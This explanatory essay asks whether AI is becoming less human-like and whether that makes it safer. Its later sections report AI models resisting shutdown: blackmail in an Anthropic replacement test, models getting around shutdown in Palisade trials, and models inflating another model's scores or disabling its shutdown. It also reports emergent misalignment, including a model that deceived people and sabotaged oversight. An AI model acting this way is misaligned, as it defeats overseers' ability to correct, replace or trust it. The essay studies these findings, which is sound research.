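Developers also use human work as their target. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and OpenAI called its automated researcher an intern. Companies that measure progress this way will put the most effort into the work people are paid to do.

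Companies that buy AI systems also have an incentive to prefer ones that work like human staff. Their job descriptions, software and managers are already suited to people, so the easiest system to adopt is one that reads the same emails, uses the same programs and takes instructions in the same way as an employee. A system that worked very differently might be more efficient, but the company would have to reorganise to use it.

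This pressure may not last. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. They only later gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to take advantage of this. Companies may likewise start with AI systems that fit into human jobs and later redesign the work around what AI does best.

Most buyers also want human-level work without human weaknesses such as fatigue. Researchers who use AI in place of human participants are an exception, because a simulated participant is useful only if it makes the mistakes people make. Oh and Gobet describe similar models that other researchers have trained on social surveys and social media.

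Developers also sometimes have good reasons to make AI less human-like. Marks and colleagues would like an assistant to be comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory and working alongside many copies of itself. Few people have had to get comfortable with any of these, so developers can't rely on human examples to teach an assistant how.

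## Reasons to expect AI to grow less like human intelligence

AI may resemble people but differ in ways that show only under unusual conditions. Sharks and dolphins similarly have much the same shape, but only the dolphin drowns if it cannot reach the surface. AI learns from what people write, but not in the way a person does, and on several tests the better systems resemble people less than weaker ones did.

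### The argument from origin

Evolution shaped the brain by favouring animals that survived and reproduced. Each child then spends years learning by looking, touching and talking, while living in a body that gets hungry and depending on other people. A neural network has none of this. It starts from random numbers, and training changes them in tiny steps to lower a penalty.

A network also gets far more language than a person does. Even the fairly small Pythia research models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 20,000 years to get through at 30,000 words a day. The kind of language differs too. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, point out that young children mostly hear speech, often addressed to them, while developers select "high-quality" text to train models.

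Pachocki concludes that because AI originates differently from human intelligence, nobody can assume it extends human principles to new cases as a human would. Suppose two pupils both answer that 7 × 8 is 56, but one has memorised the times table and the other has learned to multiply. We can't tell them apart with questions from the table, but we can by asking for 17 × 18. AI's different origin is a good reason to test it outside the range of its training, though we can't infer the results from that origin.

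It also doesn't show that AI is growing *less* human-like, because GPT-2 came from the same foreign process as today's models. To show a trend, we need a reason why more training would make models less like people, or measurements showing that it does.

### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued more generally in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, because all human brains follow one plan. Even if we count only minds that a trillion bits can describe, there could be 2 to the power of a trillion of them. A claim that all minds share some trait, such as pity, would be false if any one of them lacked it.

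In *Conscious Exotica* (2016), Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist at Imperial College London, maps possible minds by how human-like their behaviour is and by their capacity for consciousness. His map allows for beings with rich inner lives whose behaviour is too strange for us to recognise them as conscious.

However, we can't infer which minds engineers will build from the size of the space of possible minds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Language models still write sensible English because training on human text selects a very small region of that space. Such training may also select a small region of the space of minds. One account of that region is the persona selection model, in which later training selects one of the many characters the network learned to simulate.

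Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 post that predicting people is harder than being like them. Scientists who write up an experiment have already seen its results, but a network predicting the results section must work them out from the earlier pages. A perfect predictor would therefore have to know more than the people who wrote the text.

A weak network can reduce its training loss by learning what most writers know, which makes it more like them. A strong network has already learned this, so its remaining gains come from patterns that people miss or don't use. If so, networks should at first become more like people as they improve, and later less like them. Researchers have found this rise and fall in vision and in reading.

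### Vision models and monkey brains

In the early 2010s, when neural networks became good at recognising objects, neuroscientists found that activity inside the networks resembled that of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which primates use to recognise objects. A network trained only to classify pictures even matched these neurons better than one trained to predict their activity. It seemed that better AI would keep producing better models of the brain.

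Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that gains in accuracy no longer make networks better at predicting brain activity. They used Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well their activity predicts recordings from monkeys' neurons. The best scores rose until networks could correctly classify about 70 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. Those networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks have scored lower.

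Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a library that covers a decade of computer vision. Of these, 111 recognised objects as well as people do, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses about as well as MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, design nor training data explained which ones predicted those responses better.

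Linsley and colleagues think image-recognition networks have found visual strategies that primates don't use. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture that show what the object is. The researchers compared these with the parts each network relied on. The closest match was a network trained on deliberately misleading pictures, which explained about half of the variation in the human choices. More accurate networks matched people much less well, because they relied on features such as background textures and even labels.

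Developers can avoid this drift. Networks trained to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked also became better at predicting how the monkeys' neurons responded. But developers would have to aim for this, because ordinary training on internet pictures no longer produces it.

This complicates the hypothesis that all capable networks converge on one representation of the world, because networks could become more alike while becoming less like primates. But the evidence covers only object recognition in still pictures, and the networks tested are much smaller than frontier language models.

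### Predicting how people read

People spend longer reading words they don't expect. Researchers can test whether a language model's predictions resemble ours by comparing its surprisal for each word with how long readers' eyes rest on that word. Surprisal is the same −log *p* used as the penalty in pretraining.

At first, better language models also predicted human reading times better, but this relationship later reversed. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 13 models from two families. Within each family, the better a model was at predicting the next word, the worse it predicted reading times. The larger models particularly underestimated how long people spend on names. A model that has memorised thousands of articles about an obscure politician assigns the surname a high probability, but most readers don't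 expect it.

A follow-up by Oh (2023), *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models predict human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, which is less than 1 per cent of Pythia's full training run.

Michaelov and Levy offer an explanation that makes the result less significant. They found that simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it, predicted 470 people's reading times better than statistics about longer sequences did. Pythia also fit the reading times best at about the point in training when its predictions were closest to those simple statistics.

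The reason may be that the eyes move on before the brain has fitted the previous words into a full understanding of the sentence. A reader typically spends less than a quarter of a second on a word, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement before that time is up. If so, reading times would mostly reflect quick, shallow prediction.

If Michaelov and Levy are right, larger models match people's eye movements less well than smaller ones do, but their understanding isn't necessarily less like ours. That would fit the studies in which larger pretrained models matched brain recordings better and the experiments in which larger models predicted people's choices better. Whether language models are becoming less human-like therefore depends a good deal on what researchers compare.

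### Equal scores and equal mistakes

Two solvers can get the same score on a test while failing on completely different questions. Robert Geirhos and his co-authors proposed a way to measure this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They count how often two solvers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong, and correct for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

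Suppose two solvers each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 68 per cent. The value of κ (kappa) then depends on how many mistakes they share:

| Mistakes in common | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
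| All 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 12 | 72 | 16 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 | −0.25 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so it doesn't show whether the same things are difficult for people and for an AI that matches their scores. In image recognition, this measure showed little more agreement between people and networks than chance would produce, but strong agreement among different networks.

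Both findings need some correction. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) used recordings from monkeys' brains and found an average κ of 0.13 between networks and monkeys. The average between different networks was 0.23, only slightly more than the 0.22 between monkeys. The paper concludes that differences in accuracy at least partly explain the low agreement between people and networks in the earlier study.

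This matters more as AI improves. Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 questions correctly while people still answer 80, and people also make all 5 of its mistakes. The AI and people then agree on 85 questions. Chance agreement is 77 per cent, so κ is about 0.35, the highest possible score at these accuracies. An AI that surpasses people will therefore look less like them on this measure, even if people make all the same mistakes it does. The comparisons with monkeys' neurons and with ClickMe do not have this flaw, because they don't count mistakes.

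### Fractured representations

A network can also give the right answers while organising its knowledge badly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. Someone who had learned addition separately for apples and for money would have a fractured idea of addition. If learning a new price made them worse at counting apples, the two would also be entangled.

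The paper compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from an open-ended process in which people kept choosing pictures they liked and the computer produced variations on them. Others learned by ordinary training to draw the same pictures. The networks worked differently inside, even though their outputs were nearly identical. In a network from the first group, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth of a skull. In the trained networks, similar changes tended to distort the whole picture.

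If large models are fractured in this way, human-like answers to familiar questions are a poor guide to how they will handle new ones. But a language model has to answer questions on many subjects, so it has more to gain from storing each idea once than a network that draws one skull. Anthropic's experiments on Claude are some evidence against the hypothesis, because swapping "France" for "China" inside the network changed several answers at once. If Claude's idea of France were fractured, the swap would have changed only some of those answers.

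### Rewarding results instead of imitation

Pretraining trains a network to predict what people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards it for succeeding at a task, whether or not it does so the way a human would.

For example, suppose a model solves one kind of problem by a human-like method 99 per cent of the time and by a strange method 1 per cent of the time. The human-like method works in 60 per cent of attempts and the strange one in 80 per cent. The developer keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce the mix of methods in them. After one round, the strange method's share is 1.3 per cent. After 16 rounds it is just over half, and after 32 it is 99 per cent. Training the model to imitate people would have kept it at 1 per cent. The strange method's share can grow only if the model sometimes tries it, because training can't reward a method the model never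 uses.

The classic case is the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself. DeepMind also trained a similar network on games between people. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but within a day of training AlphaGo Zero was beating it. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi the same way, starting with only the rules.

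AlphaZero still resembled human players in some ways. It defeated Stockfish, then the leading chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, which is closer to how people play. Later research found that its network had also developed concepts human players use, such as king safety, perhaps because there are a limited number of good ways to think about chess.

Reasoning models start from human text, so they have to change more before they stop resembling it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through rewards, without human examples of reasoning. It switched between languages while reasoning. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the model became easier to read but slightly worse at solving problems.

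GPT-6 Astra shows something similar in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented a shorthand for its notes while playing unfamiliar games. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for three changes, in order, to the game's colour-8 and colour-10 mechanisms. People invent shorthand too, and chess players have used one for centuries, so this isn't alien in itself. The larger change, measured by the AI Security Institute, is that Astra can solve much longer maths problems than its predecessor without writing anything down.

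### An uneven profile of abilities

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The same model scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple puzzle games, as OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A person with that combination of abilities would be hard to find.

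The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, attributes the unevenness to how reasoning models learn. They do well when they have enough knowledge of a field and a program can check their answers exactly, as in mathematics and coding. People's ability to reason, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a field, the foundation says.

Human reasoning also depends on familiar content. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people have to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most get it right when a rule with the same logic is about who may drink alcohol. The difference between human and AI reasoning here is therefore one of degree, though it may be large.

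It is also unclear what would make an AI's skill profile more human. Suppose an AI works 4 times as fast as a person at coding, twice as fast at maths and 1/128 as fast at puzzles. A year later, it is 32, 64 and 2 times as fast as a person at these tasks. The gap between its best and worst skills has shrunk from a factor of 512 to a factor of 32, so its profile is much more even. But its average distance from the human level has grown from 3.3 doublings to 4.

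Pachocki adds that as AI surpasses people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is. A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier ones, but AI's abilities are too uneven for examiners to assume the same of it.

### ARC-AGI-3

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and comes without instructions. The player has to act to find out what it controls, what counts as winning and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

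The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a typical person who completed it:

(human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

People can solve every game, though not every person can solve all of them. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept those that at least two completed. Many games had six or more successful players. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. The company has an interest in a low figure, but it based the estimate on the official records of play.

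When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

The gap between these two scores shows how much the results depended on memory. According to OpenAI, the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes would also play badly. Some of the early gap between people and AI therefore came from differences in test conditions.

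Differences in perception may also explain part of the gap. People see the board at a glance, but a model receives it as 4,096 numbers. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. With the raw numbers, it used more than 200 actions and failed. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. When it could also write small search programs, it needed 6, while people need about 10. Banwait ran this test only once. The foundation disagrees that perception is the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a version of one game with a specially built harness that did not change how it received the frames. With the same harness, it scored zero on another game. The two views are compatible if different games are hard for different reasons.

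Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of the test set-up. That is a fair objection to treating 99.9 per cent as the main figure, but a weak one to the 62.7 per cent score, for which every model gets the same minimal harness. Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which should make such training less useful.

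The rise to 62.7 per cent is a large gain in capability. AI has also become more like people in one respect, since the ability to learn a new game from little experience had been one of the clearest remaining differences between them. Once a model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could solve the games.

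But with OpenAI's memory tools, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It also seems to work differently from people. It turned each scene into coordinates and rules, and in a separate test where it could run code, it built a small library of programs for a single maze game, including separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards. People in the tests managed without such tools.

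Astra also cost more per game than the human testers. Its run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they completed.

Researchers could better test how alike Astra and people are by checking whether both find the same levels hard. With so few failures left, κ would not help much, but researchers could compare how many actions Astra and people took on each level. If the levels that needed the most exploration from people also needed the most from Astra, that would suggest that both learn the game in a similar way. The high score doesn't show whether they do, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games are closed and fully predictable, unlike most of the world.

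### Yann LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that people and animals learn mainly by watching the world and acting in it, which gives them an inner "world model" they can use to predict the effects of their actions. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 got from text. Late in 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds AI around world models.

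LeCun agrees that today's AI is unlike us, but he expects the difference to hold it back. He thinks AI would need to learn more like a human child to make further progress and match people.

Several results count against his view. In 2022, for example, he said that no language model, however large, would ever learn from text that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

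He has also argued that mistakes must accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of introducing a mistake, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be right. The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Models now use about 500,000 tokens on a day's worth of research tasks. If they could never recover, succeeding half the time at that length would require making no more than about one mistake per 700,000 tokens. They make mistakes more often than that, and reasoning models can notice and correct many of them.

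Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more direct evidence, because the games require the abilities that LeCun says language models lack. A player has to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves and plan its actions accordingly, and ARC Prize says that Astra can do this. LeCun can still reply that a grid of coloured squares is a world already reduced to symbols, while a child has to cope with spilled milk and slippery floors. How well such systems would learn to handle the physical world therefore remains an open question, but AI research, the work that matters most for losing control of AI development, is done almost entirely in symbols.

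## Whether human likeness makes AI safer or more dangerous

AI resembles people in some ways and differs from them in others. People disagree about which should worry us, and they hold four positions:

| | Safer, because | More dangerous, because |
|---|---|---|
| AI is like people | people can predict it, and it may share their values | it may inherit human ambition, deceit and the wish to survive |
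| AI is unlike people | it may have no drives of its own | it may not extend the values it learned to new situations as a person would |

Several of these can be true at once, because a system can share our concepts without sharing our motives. Likeness alone also doesn't determine whether a system is safe. A chess engine is harmless even though it is very unlike a person, and a human fraudster is dangerous partly because he understands his victims well.

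### Shared values and missing drives

We find it easier to predict a mind like our own because we can imagine what we would do in its place. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests this could also work for a machine copied in detail from a person's brain, because it might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Language models are less closely connected to people, since they learn mainly from what people write.

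The text a model is trained on affects how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Imitation can therefore make a model safer or more dangerous, and developers can partly control which. However, the models in the study were far smaller than frontier models.

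A system can be predictable and still dangerous, like a thief who predictably steals. Human decency also depends partly on circumstances that AI doesn't share. People who cheat may lose friends or go to prison, and they can't make a thousand copies of themselves. A model could have roughly human values and still behave worse than most people, much as some decent people behave badly once they have unchecked power.

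Pachocki worries about AI being unlike humans because a model may extend what it learned in ways no person would. He adds that AI systems now have to deal with many other AI systems, and must keep their values whether or not they believe people are watching. A model that learns not to deceive customers may still deceive another company's agent, or the monitor that checks its work. People also make such exceptions, but we have long experience with the kinds they make.

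One argument that AI would be safer if it were unlike humans is that evolution gave us a fear of death and a desire for status, and training need not give AI either. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence must have no disposition to preserve itself, and that it would then not resist shutdown. Bostrom agrees that designers could build a machine that places no value on its own survival. But he argues that it might still protect itself, however unlike us it is, because surviving would help it achieve its goals.

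### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, one it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine could therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming unintelligent, which might not stay intelligent.

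Bostrom argues that even a highly intelligent machine might not discover what is right and then do it. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might never form those beliefs.

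When Bostrom argues that a clever machine could have a monstrous goal, he is talking only about abilities such as planning. Others might call such a machine irrational, but it could still have those abilities. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning his week.

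The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) points out that Bostrom's replies assume final goals can be stable and overriding. People's goals often change as they learn, and a machine's might too. Bostrom needs such goals only to be possible, which makes his thesis easier to defend but less informative. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

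Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on a superintelligent machine being kind, but it doesn't show that an unkind one is likely, because developers don't pick goals at random. Bostrom says the thesis leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal, although he expected simple goals to be easier to build in than human values. Language models have made that expectation less certain, because they learn a great deal about human values before anyone trains them to pursue a goal.

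### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

A machine with almost any goal, whether curing a disease or counting grains of sand, will usually do better with more money and computing power, and worse if somebody turns it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He compares it to filling in a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do that, but most people do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. Similarly, a machine with no fear of death could avoid shutdown because being turned off would get in the way of its goal.

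An AI could also have a reason to stop people from changing its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. Bostrom thinks software may have more reason to preserve its goals than to survive, because an exact copy can replace a program with nothing lost. This matters for control of AI development because a model that helped train its successor could serve its goals by passing them on, without resisting its own shutdown.

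Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, some of which may favour shutdown. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance if it stops. If finishing is worth 1 to the agent and respecting a request to stop is worth *w*, then resisting is worth 0.9 and complying is worth 0.1 + *w*, so the agent complies if *w* is above 0.8. The task gives the agent a reason to resist, but we can't tell whether it will without knowing *w*.

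A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley seems to rule this out. It shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will always try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. But one assumption is that the agent cares only about what results from interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad says some natural responses reject this assumption. He also gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when asked.

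Thorstad's other main objection is that arguments about existential risk depend on agents resisting shutdown even when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin many goals, so most agents would have a reason to avoid one. This is a good reply to predictions of extinction, but it is less reassuring about control of AI development, which people could lose through a long series of small refusals and evasions, none of them catastrophic.

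If Bostrom is right, the danger comes from capable systems whose goals conflict with ours. How closely a system resembles a person doesn't determine whether it would resist shutdown. The hope that an alien machine will have no drives is therefore justified only if the machine pursues little beyond a narrow task, as a chess engine does, or puts enough weight on stopping when people ask.

### Emergent misalignment

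The best experimental evidence about inherited motives comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on 8 selected questions unrelated to code, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

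In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the same effect without the code when they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning also caused misalignment, even though a reward is only a number, not an example of a malicious character. The researchers concluded that the training may draw on something already in the model.

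They found a likely candidate, a pattern of internal activity they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models wrote in their chains of thought about having a "bad boy persona".

All this favours the view that likeness is dangerous. The persona that emerged was a villain any reader would recognise. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. But the same likeness made the problem fairly easy to fix. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

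Some later results fit the idea of a character less well. Vetter and colleagues found that training on the villain stories themselves did not reliably make a model misaligned, while training on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, produced broad misalignment by training on human-written answers to online chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. It is hard to see how a good chemistry answer would suggest a malicious author. The question-and-answer format may matter more than the author, since the chemistry data used it too.

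Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case against the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test question was from the training examples inside the model before any harmful training. The further away a question was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Changing the format of the examples but not their content cut the effect by an average of 52.5 per cent. When the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character, its answers did not become less evil with distance in this way.

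A person who had turned malicious would presumably stay malicious if the format of a question changed, so Li and colleagues' results support Pachocki's worry that models don't extend what they learn as people do. The results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but not against a partial shift towards one, which Nadaf's own experiments support. Before one model had any harmful training, he found a pattern in it linked to reckless characters. Blocking the pattern during harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the model without that training raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so this is not yet a practical fix.

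A less dramatic result from Wang and colleagues may matter more for the oversight of AI research. When they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it did not become broadly malicious like a film villain, but it did become more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

### A model that resists shutdown

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers had left the model only two real options: accept replacement or try blackmail. In most runs it chose blackmail. There are at least three explanations for behaviour like this.

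The model may have imitated a fictional character, since many stories about AI feature machines that fight to survive, and the test resembled one of these stories. Anthropic now favours this explanation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes its researchers as saying that the model "most likely" learned such behaviour from science fiction. Anthropic also says that it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the right training could remove a behaviour whatever its cause.

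The model may instead have pursued a goal that it could not achieve if it were replaced. This explanation, known as instrumental convergence, does not depend on the model having learned the behavior from stories.

Alternatively, training may have taught the model to finish tasks whatever gets in the way. Reinforcement learning rewards success, and a model that stops early usually fails. The trained model could then work around a shutdown command as it would a broken file, even if it had no plan beyond the task.

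An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research fits this last explanation fairly well. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2 per cent. *Existential Indifference* cites rates of up to 97 per cent in Palisade's trials despite explicit instructions not to interfere, so the rate clearly depends a lot on the exact set-up.

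Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure, in which the model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem:

| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| That it might get a shutdown warning and must comply | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the maths | 100% |
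| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the maths | 100% |

Researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the model's resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive did. When the model failed to comply, its reasoning often included speculation about whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

A reader replied that these results also fit instrumental convergence. On this view, the model infers that staying on would help it, but gives more weight to a clear instruction. One of the investigators answered that this is true only in a narrow sense, because the model's aim of staying on was limited to one task and it showed no general tendency to preserve itself. The reader doubted that the distinction matters, since a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

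Other evidence is harder to explain by persistence. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that researchers in California gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. All seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its test scores, although nobody had asked them to or stressed the importance of any goal. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. A model that cared only about finishing its task would have let the shutdown happen. The researchers don't know the cause, but they suggest it could be role-play, patterns in the training data, too broad an idea of harm, or a real motive to preserve other models.

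Behaviour alone can't identify the cause. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes how researchers used simple examples to train a model to argue for its own continued operation, and the model then did so in new scenarios. To tell the three explanations apart, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and see whether the resistance continues:

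| Change to the test | If the model imitates a character | If it pursues a long-term goal | If it only persists at tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for shutdown after the task is finished | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Guarantee that a better system will take over its work and goals | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Remove stories about rebellious AI from pretraining | Stops | Continues | Continues |

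The second row applies only if the model values survival solely as a means to other goals. If it valued survival for its own sake, even a perfect replacement would not satisfy it. Researchers would also have to keep the instructions about priority unclear in every version, because a clear order to stop could hide all three causes.

In the Google DeepMind test that matches the first row, shutdown came after the maths, and the model stopped resisting. Google DeepMind's test with a newer model doesn't settle the second row, because the researchers had already told the model that shutdown took priority. For the third, Tice and colleagues showed that researchers can vary the text about AI in a small model's training data, but repeating this with a frontier model would be very expensive. A cheaper test would keep the stakes the same but rewrite the scene so that it no longer resembles a familiar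 story.

The blackmail may have had more than one cause. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that blackmail and similar scheming came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and almost disappeared without that language. If the model were only copying a story, the threat of replacement should have been enough to trigger the blackmail. But machines obsessed with their missions are also common in fiction, so the model could still have been copying a story.

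The cause of a model's misbehavior matters because the remedies differ. Better training text could correct a model that imitates villains, and clear instructions could correct one that persists too long at a task. A model with a long-term goal would be much harder to correct, because behaving well during tests could hide the goal.

### Replacing people

Human-like AI can also do harm while doing exactly what its owners want. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson described one such harm in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. Turing had proposed testing whether machines could pass for people in conversation, and Brynjolfsson thinks too many engineers, executives and policymakers have since aimed to copy human abilities. A machine with the same abilities as a worker competes with that worker, while one with different abilities can make the worker more valuable.

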